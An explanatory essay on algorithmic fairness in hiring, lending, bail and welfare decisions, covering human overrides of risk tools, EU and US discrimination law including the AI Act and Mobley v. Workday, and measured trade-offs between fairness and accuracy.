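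A judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence despite being more likely to reoffend, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. Longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to justify, unless those defendants differed in some relevant way that the records did not show. Removing judges' discretion would have prevented both departures.

In a sample of 62 bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some did better than an algorithm when they overrode its predictions, and others did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers then collected details from case files that were available to both groups of judges but that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people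 with an out-of-state address, which is a weak sign of whether a defendant will break the conditions of release. A court could use such findings to tell judges which facts justify an override, instead of allowing or forbidding all overrides.

Sometimes advice has little effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial with 1,891 cases in which the court followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Error rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without the tool, for either sex or any racial group. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial, or at least its first published analysis, involved only one judge.

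Lee and colleagues similarly found that, at a selective American university, a more favourable score from a model did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. They trained two models that were about equally accurate but gave over 70 per cent of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The scores' limited influence protects applicants from the quirks of a particular model, but it also means a fairer model might have changed very few decisions.

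Human oversight can reduce discrimination only if people recognise bad advice, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the faulty Allegheny scores, which found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The Allegheny staff may have done better because they had a detailed report to check the score against.

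### Hiding group membership from the model

Developers often remove race or sex from a model's inputs, hoping to make its predictions more equal. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) showed that this can make the final decisions less equal when a biased person makes them.

Suppose a manager estimates how well applicants will do in a job, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among applicants with the same qualifications, men average 71 and women 69, but the manager believes they average 75 and 65. A model that ignores sex gives an average of 70 for applicants with these qualifications. This doesn't correct the manager's beliefs, because 75 and 65 also average 70. A model that uses sex gives 71 for men and 69 for women. If the manager weights these figures and the earlier beliefs equally, the estimate becomes (75 + 71)/2 = 73 for men and (65 + 69)/2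 = 67 for women.

| Who estimates | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores sex, alone | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Model that uses sex, alone | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Manager alone | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Manager with the model that ignores sex | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Manager with the model that uses sex | 73 | 67 | 6 |

The model that ignores sex leaves the manager's gap at 10 points, while the other model reduces it to six. An auditor who examined only the models would still prefer the first, because it has no gap itself.

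Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate how well others had done in a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, plus the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated men higher overall, although women had done better. When it included only people of the test-taker's gender, the gap between participants' average ratings of men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

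The researchers call these results preliminary. Participants misjudged how education and age related to maths scores for each gender, which lowered their estimates for women overall. Unlike in the example, they did not rate women below men with the same age and education. The group-specific average still helped because it corrected the estimates whatever the source of the mistake.

The remedy depends on sound data. If the manager's prejudice had shaped the past performance ratings used to train the model, a group-specific average would repeat that prejudice and make it look more authoritative. Despite this result, a model that does not use race may sometimes correct a biased person's judgment. The Colorado tool did not use race, but a low score may have given workers specific information about a family they would otherwise have judged by a stereotype.

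### How people judge the comparison

Public opinion affects whether these tools are used. Grimon and Mills report that some American states have held back from using algorithms in child protection because of concerns about bias. They also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which most of the public was not optimistic about the benefits of AI in areas such as criminal justice.

Opinions are more divided when people compare AI with a human decision-maker. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which employees thought AI would evaluate their performance more fairly and accurately than the average manager, and another in which people recruited online rated AI hiring decisions as fairer than human ones. In a third study, on résumé screening, applicants tended to see AI as less fair. The studies covered different tasks and groups of people, so they do not show a general preference for either.

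These opinions are also a poor guide to how a particular system treats people. A Danish jobseeker who trusted AI to be more impartial than a recruiter would have been wrong about Jobindex, where the AI's own lists were the least fair to women. Applicants could not have discovered this from experience, because someone who is not contacted does not know who else was on the list.

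## What the law allows developers to do about bias

Jobseekers cannot see how a system treats other people, so the developer or employer usually has to look for differences between groups, which requires data on race or sex. In the EU, a developer may have trouble holding such data at all. American employers can collect it fairly freely, but they risk breaking the law if they use it to change who gets selected.

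### Testing for bias in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and someone who needs a job or a loan may not feel able to refuse. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can usually compare results for men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

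The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, created a conflict with this restriction. Under Article 10, the providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop them) must look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. A provider that does not know anyone's ethnicity will struggle to find ethnic bias. Article 10(5) therefore let providers process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

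1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
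6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. It moved this exception to a new Article 4a, kept the same conditions, and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as employers and cities, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Under Article 4a, this wider permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

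The permission already applies, but the Omnibus postponed the duty on high-risk providers. The duty now starts on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it starts on August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

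The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities accepted the idea but wanted a narrow scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test for everyone.

The safeguards could hinder good testing. The bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check reversed when the city tried it on new applicants. A provider that deletes its data after one correction would have to collect more to check whether the correction had lasted. The ban on access by other parties could also make independent audits difficult.

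### How European law judges the result

European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than a person in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its means are proportionate to that aim. Suppose a bank's model favours applicants with long credit histories and therefore refuses recent immigrants more often than other applicants. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the bank would also have to show that the length of a credit history improves its predictions and that no less harmful method would achieve the same aim. If another model predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap in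 refusal rates, the bank's justification is weak. Direct discrimination by race is much harder to defend, because EU law allows it only in a few cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job.

The justification test has no fixed threshold like the American four-fifths rule, which makes it flexible but hard to predict. A rejected customer must first show that the model disadvantages a protected group, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the customer cannot see whom else the bank refused. Some unfair treatment falls outside discrimination law. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter. Unless such numbers are associated with ethnicity or another protected characteristic, the customer probably has no discrimination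 claim.

Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, so they are direct discrimination unless they qualify as positive action, the European term for measures that help a disadvantaged group. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that favoured women over equally qualified men, as long as the employer considered each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that put less qualified candidates first. An automatic lower cut-off for one group would probably fail under these rulings. A developer could argue that people with different scores are equally qualified because the score understates one group's ability, but would need good evidence.

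### What American employers may do

American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which depends on a practice's effects. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. This rule may exclude more women than men, so the employer needs a business reason for it. A disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, has three steps:

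1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the difference between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that works as well and has less disparate impact.

Employers may collect data on race and sex to test for discriminatory effects, but lenders have less freedom. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants about race and sex but generally forbids asking applicants for other loans, except when a lender is testing its own compliance.

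The law is stricter about corrections. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end race-norming, in which government employment offices ranked each applicant only against others of the same race. Group-specific thresholds do much the same thing, so the ban clearly covers them when a model scores a test such as pymetrics' games. A résumé may not count as a test, but a separate cut-off for each race would still be disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues' method of adjusting inputs in the bail data would face the same objection in hiring, because it gives different scores to people with identical records.

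Reweighting and constrained training are harder to classify. They use race or sex while fitting the model, but the finished model applies one formula and one cut-off to everybody. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A developer who retrains a model before release can argue that this is test design, but replacing a model after seeing who passed is more like what New Haven did.

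The table summarises how each remedy probably stands.

| Remedy | Where group data is used | EU | US hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for gaps | In the test only | Allowed, with conditions for special categories | Allowed |
| Better label or more varied data | In choosing or checking the data | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Reweighting or constrained training | In training | Probably allowed | Disputed |
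| Group-specific thresholds | In every decision | Unlawful unless valid positive action | Forbidden for employment tests |

Training a system to predict a better label, such as illness instead of medical spending, is among the easiest remedies to defend because it makes the system serve its purpose better, regardless of the effect on racial disparities.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

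In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in July 2026 the Education Department did the same for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

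Credit regulators have moved in the same direction. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. That November the CFPB proposed removing the concept from Regulation B. These moves weaken the pressure on lenders to look for less discriminatory models. Mortgage lenders still have a reason to look, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

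For employers, the most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June 9 memorandum that rejected the EEOC's hiring guidelines. It accepts disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, and it makes each of the three steps of a disparate-impact case harder for applicants. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the gap. The employer then need only show that the practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Any alternative the applicants propose must work as well and cost no more, so a fairer model that made slightly more mistakes would not qualify.

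Under the memorandum's reasoning, reweighting and constrained training could also be unlawful. The office argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. One of the opinions it cites for this is a dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to review a ruling that upheld a school's race-neutral admissions policy. The argument is hard to reconcile with the third step. An employer that learns of an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap could be liable for refusing it and, on the office's reading, for adopting it to narrow the gap.

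The memorandum does not bind courts. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that the memorandum changes neither Title VII nor earlier rulings, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. The memorandum also does not address the federal law on age discrimination.

The EEOC has continued to drop earlier anti-discrimination measures. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Those figures describe employees, not applicants,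 so they could not show whether a particular model was biased, but they could suggest where to look.

### The case against Workday

Private lawsuits and state law matter more now that federal agencies are withdrawing. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability at the many employers that use it. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the company can be directly liable for what it did on employers' behalf from its California headquarters, whether or not those employers are liable.

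Lin also let one applicant argue that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026).

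The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and the applicants may struggle to prove that it does. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the ruling relied on the company's account that its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results for legal advice. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their tests too. Such protection may encourage companies to test, since the results are less likely to be used against them, but it also keeps those results from the people the software rejected.

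The court has also not yet decided whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the members. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Lin has ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims, so a higher court may have to settle the question.

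### Whether "less biased than our staff" is a defence

Neither British nor US law accepts as a complete defence that a program is no more biased than the people it replaced. The Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's had broken the law even though its program copied the staff's decisions. A program less biased than the staff could also be unlawful, because the law compares how groups fare under the current practice, not whether they fared worse under the old one. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), when an employer argued that its overall promotion figures made up for a test that had screened out a higher proportion of Black candidates than white ones.

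Some states may be stricter. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers there presumably could not blame the software, but they may still be able to present evidence about their recruiters.

Such evidence can help an employer in other ways. If its recruiters were more biased than the model, going back to them would not be a less discriminatory alternative, although using another model might be. Replacing biased recruiters with a fairer model also suggests that the employer did not intend to discriminate, which would matter a great deal if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. Workday already uses a comparison with human decisions to dispute causation. It argues that the applicants describe being rejected or hearing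 nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software had no effect, because it does not compare how often the two groups of employers rejected the applicants.

The main argument for a full defence is that the present rules can discourage improvement. A model leaves a record of every decision, which makes a gap between groups easier to prove, while the decisions of dozens of recruiters are hard to compare. An employer that switches to a fairer model could therefore be more likely to lose a lawsuit. A defence would remove this reason for keeping the recruiters.

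But an employer would have to prove that its own staff had discriminated, which few would want to do, and it would hold most of the evidence. Even Amsterdam, which had studied its caseworkers' bias, could not tell whether they would have treated the pilot's applicants better. A full defence could also let an employer rely on its recruiters' past record long after better models had become available. Courts would do better to consider the improvement when they choose a remedy. A court could find a model unlawful but let the employer keep using it while looking for a fairer one, so that applicants do not return to more biased recruiters in the meantime.

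## How much accuracy equal treatment costs

In both American and European law, a discrimination case can depend on whether a fairer model would have served the same purpose about as well. Many developers expect a fairer model to be less accurate, because a model that must also treat groups equally has less freedom to maximise accuracy. Researchers have measured accuracy losses ranging from almost nothing to enough to make a model useless. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "accuracy".

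### Three meanings of accuracy

An accurate model can mean one that matches the recorded labels, matches what really happened, or leads to good decisions. Suppose a college wants to predict which of 100 women and 100 men will pass a course, and 60 of each will. The training labels are teachers' guesses. The teachers are right about every woman, but they wrongly guess that 20 of the 60 passing men will fail.

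| | Men predicted to pass (of whom do) | Agreement with teachers | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the teachers | 40 (40) | 100% | 90% |
| Corrected model | 60 (55) | 90% | 95% |

The correction lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points when measured against the teachers' guesses, but raises it by five when measured against the real results. The gain depends on men and women being equally likely to pass. If the teachers had been right about the men, the same correction would have reduced accuracy on both measures.

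Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found this pattern in real data on 856 school students. The data come from Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, who paired the students' actual results with guesses by people who were biased against men. Among models trained on the guesses, the fairer ones agreed less with the guesses and more with the actual results. The correction methods that looked best on the guesses did worse on the results. Few data sets contain both biased guesses and actual results. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* points out that earlier tests of this kind relied on simulated data, which may miss the complexity of real decisions.

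In 2019 Michael Wick and colleagues used a controlled experiment to argue that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes how they added increasing amounts of bias to a data set, either in the labels or in the selection of people, and tested models on both fair and unfair data. Reweighting corrected for the biased selection but not for the biased labels. One can therefore expect a correction to improve real accuracy only if it matches the cause of the bias.

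Even perfect predictions can lead to poor decisions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines a college that predicts which students will drop out. One student is struggling with the work, and another plans to leave to run a start-up. A model that flags both is correct, but academic counselling will help the first student much more. Most studies of how much accuracy is lost by making algorithms fairer measure only whether predictions match the recorded label.

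### The frontier between two groups' errors

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) offers a way to tell whether a developer faces a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It compares all the models that could be built from a given set of inputs by their error rates for two groups, e₁ and e₂. One model beats another if e₁, e₂ and the gap |e₁ − e₂| are all at least as small and at least one is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the models that no other model beats.

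In an example adapted from theirs, a lender knows only whether applicants move house often. Richer people tend to move for new jobs, and poorer people because of evictions. Suppose 80 per cent of richer frequent movers would repay a loan, compared with 40 per cent of other richer applicants. Among poorer applicants, 40 per cent of frequent movers would repay, compared with 80 per cent of the rest. Half of each income group moves often.

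| Rule | Wrong decisions, richer | Wrong decisions, poorer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Approve frequent movers | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Approve everyone else | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Approve richer movers and poorer non-movers | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A lender that approves half the applicants at random is inside the frontier, because approving everyone would reduce errors for both groups without creating a gap between them. Once it approves everyone, it faces a trade-off. No rule based only on how often applicants move would reduce errors further for both groups. Approving only frequent movers, for example, would reduce errors by 10 points for richer applicants but raise them by 30 points for poorer ones.

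The last rule also uses the applicant's group, and it outperforms all the others. Liang and colleagues proved that adding group identity improves every point on the frontier when the inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the best rule for each group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. The inputs here meet that condition.

Inputs can also be "group-skewed", meaning that they predict better for the same group whether the developer uses the rule that is best for that group or the one that is best for the other. In another of the paper's examples, the best use of a yes-or-no score is wrong about 25 per cent of one group and 33 per cent of the other. A developer who cannot use group identity can close the gap only by ignoring the score, which raises both error rates to 50 per cent. A developer who can use it can leave the second group's error rate at 33 per cent and make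 the score less accurate for the first group until its error rate is also 33 per cent. This equalises the error rates without making predictions more accurate for either group, but the second group is no worse off.

The same reasoning applies to university admissions. A university that may consider group identity does better to keep an informative test score in some form, for example by reporting it only for standout students from the disadvantaged group. A university that may not consider group identity, as in California, could reasonably drop the score if it cares enough about equality. American employers often face a similar restriction, because the law forbids them to adjust test scores by race or sex.

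A developer has to estimate the frontier from data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends the method to data with selective labels.

### What studies have measured

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) report some of the most encouraging results in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could not help everyone who needed it. A Kansas county offered mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, a Californian city inspected apartment buildings for safety, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out. The fourth programme, which was hypothetical, would help 1,000 American classroom fundraising appeals.

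The researchers measured recall, the share of people in need whom the model selects. Before correction, recall in Kansas was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the gap between pupils who were old for their year and other pupils was even larger. The researchers then used past data to set a separate threshold for each group, so that recall was equal and the total number of places stayed the same. When they tested these thresholds on later data, the gaps shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

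By comparison, the Broward County researchers estimated that equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7 per cent. Removing racial differences from the inputs in New York's bail data raised the error by only about half a per cent. Like the COMPAS data, the Kansas result relies on a label that depends partly on policing, in this case a jail booking, so stable precision does not prove that the programme reached the right people.

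*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods for reducing bias on seven image collections. The researchers first tuned an ordinary model carefully, because any correction looks good next to a badly tuned one. Most of the methods did not reliably beat this model. These are the results for two collections of skin images, averaged over five runs.

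| Groups compared and method | AUC overall | AUC, worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: ordinary model | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| Age: random changes to training images | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 |
| Age: penalty for group differences | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Skin type: ordinary model | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| Skin type: random changes to training images | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.025 |
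| Skin type: penalty for group differences | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.018 |

Tan and colleagues recommend the random changes, a standard technique not designed to reduce bias, because they found that it improved fairness without a loss of accuracy. It improved overall performance on all seven collections and performance for the worse-served group on six, but it narrowed the gap between groups on only two. A developer who wants equality would therefore judge the method much less favourably than one who wants to help the worse-served group. The penalty, by contrast, narrowed the gap in the age comparison by making the model worse for both groups.

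Accuracy can depend more on which correction method is used than on whether one is used at all. In a test by Defrance and colleagues, an uncorrected model predicted people's public health coverage with 78.8 per cent accuracy. They then required each group's selection rate to be within 10 per cent of the average, looking at sex, age and race separately. Group-specific thresholds met this limit with 77.5 per cent accuracy, while the constrained training method of Agarwal and colleagues met it with 49.6 per cent. The other eight methods could not meet it.

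No method is best everywhere. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of 17 methods whose effects depended on the task, the model and the protected characteristic. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that conventional corrections consistently outperformed those that rely on a language model's prompt and examples, at least on tabular data.

### Why the cost varies

Suppose an employer has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each group, and can tell perfectly who is qualified. If 60 people in one group and 40 in the other are qualified, equal selection rates would require the employer to refuse ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. That makes 20 wrong decisions, or 10 per cent. If 52 and 48 were qualified, there would be 4 wrong decisions, or 2 per cent. Equalising error rates would add no wrong decisions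 in either case, because a perfect selector makes no errors. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how far the base rates differ and on which measure the employer equalises.

Because real models make mistakes, equalising their error rates across groups can also reduce accuracy substantially, especially when the inputs predict much better for one group. Where many models predict almost equally well, as in lending, a developer can often narrow the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

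Rodolfa and colleagues may have found only small losses because the programmes had few places. When a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the threshold are nearly all at high risk. Suppose the Kansas programme gave 50 of its 500 places to different people, and that 55 per cent of those who lost a place and 50 per cent of those who gained one would have returned to jail. Precision would fall by half a percentage point. The researchers suspect that the loss of precision would be larger in a programme with more places, because the threshold may have to change more. However, precision in Kansas fell little, if at all, at every programme size they tried.

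Biased test labels can even make a real improvement look like a loss, as in the school data.

### Making the better-treated group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that developers often achieve equality by "levelling down", making the better-treated group worse off without helping anyone else. Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. The numbers used here are invented and assume 100 future cancers in each group.

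| | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Extra wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 | – |
| Flag more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 5 |
| Also flag fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 7 |
| Flag many more Black patients instead | 80 | 80 | 25 |

Finding the first ten extra cancers means flagging 25 Black patients just below the threshold. That adds 15 false alarms and removes ten missed cancers, a net increase of five errors. Finding another ten means flagging 40 more patients with lower predicted risk, which adds 20 more errors. No longer flagging 18 white patients just above the threshold adds only two errors, because it misses ten cancers but removes eight false alarms.

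A developer who wants the most accurate model with equal recall will therefore choose 70 and 70. The last step towards equality misses ten more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients. Raising recall to 80 and 80 would find 20 more cancers in all but cause 45 more false alarms. A hospital would probably prefer that, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

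Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that both reduced performance for the better-treated group while raising it for the other. Reports usually give only the gap between groups, so readers can't see this loss. They propose instead setting a minimum for every group, such as finding at least 80 per cent of cancers, and accepting a larger loss of overall accuracy.

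One reply is that the advantaged group's loss usually comes with a gain for the disadvantaged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each involving one protected characteristic. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64 per cent of cases and fell in 3 per cent, while the advantaged group's fell in 52 per cent and rose in 7 per cent. Redistribution of this kind is easier to defend than making everyone worse off, but these results do not show that the advantaged group's losses were necessary.

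The same researchers tested that by applying the strongest method, MirrorFair, to the disadvantaged group alone. That group did about as well as under the full correction, and accuracy was not significantly different in 28 of the 32 tasks, but the difference in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks. These results call for some caution because three of the five data sets were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes as unsuitable for comparing such methods.

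Levelling up also requires spare capacity. A hospital can order more scans, but the Kansas programme had only 500 places, so it could reach more non-white people only by reaching fewer white people. In hiring or lending, part of the better-treated group's advantage may come from discrimination, and the group has a weak claim to keep that part.

Some people also value equality for its own sake. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 per cent of participants were willing to choose a more equal division of money even if it left everyone with less. That is a respectable minority view about money, but few patients would accept a missed cancer diagnosis for the sake of equality. The objection is therefore strongest in medicine, where helping one patient often takes nothing from another, and weakest where people compete for a fixed number of places.

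### Criticism of the statistics themselves

Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she criticises "naïve optimization", in which a developer asks for the best-performing model that also meets a condition such as selecting equal numbers of men and women. She says there are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. For example, if a hiring model rejects mothers because of career breaks, the developer could equalise the numbers by selecting more women without children, which would not help the mothers.

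Weerts also argues that a statistic can show how large a difference is, but not whether it is justified or how it affects people. Weerts would rather address the causes of discrimination than optimise the algorithm afterwards, and suggests that a government worried about fraud might do better to prevent it than to build a fair system for detecting it.

Narayanan goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Even if ProPublica had found no racial difference in COMPAS, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Judging by the answers, detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious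 crime, and no existing tool can identify them, a problem that equal error rates would not solve.

A hiring tool can also pass a bias audit even if it is useless. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors have been far more willing to advertise bias audits than to let outsiders test whether their products predict job performance.

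Results also depend on what people do with a score. According to a study that Narayanan quotes, risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. The best remedy may be to change something other than the model. For example, a government that wants to help poor families might do more good by paying for extra places than by improving the model that allocates them.

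These are good reasons not to treat equal statistics as proof of fairness, but not reasons to stop measuring. Some statistics describe real outcomes quite directly. A missed cancer harms the patient, and a gap in missed cancers between groups shows who bears more of that harm. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check partly because the city had counted whom the system wrongly flagged. Narayanan accepts that public pressure over biased algorithms has had some successes, such as Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener.

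Narayanan thinks fairness statistics can warn of discrimination but should never be constraints a system must satisfy. Mittelstadt and colleagues also support using them for diagnosis. This seems right for choosing a model, though a regulator may still need a threshold to decide which employers to investigate. The hiring example suggests that an auditor who already has the applicants' scores and groups could improve such an investigation by also asking for evidence that the scores predict job performance.
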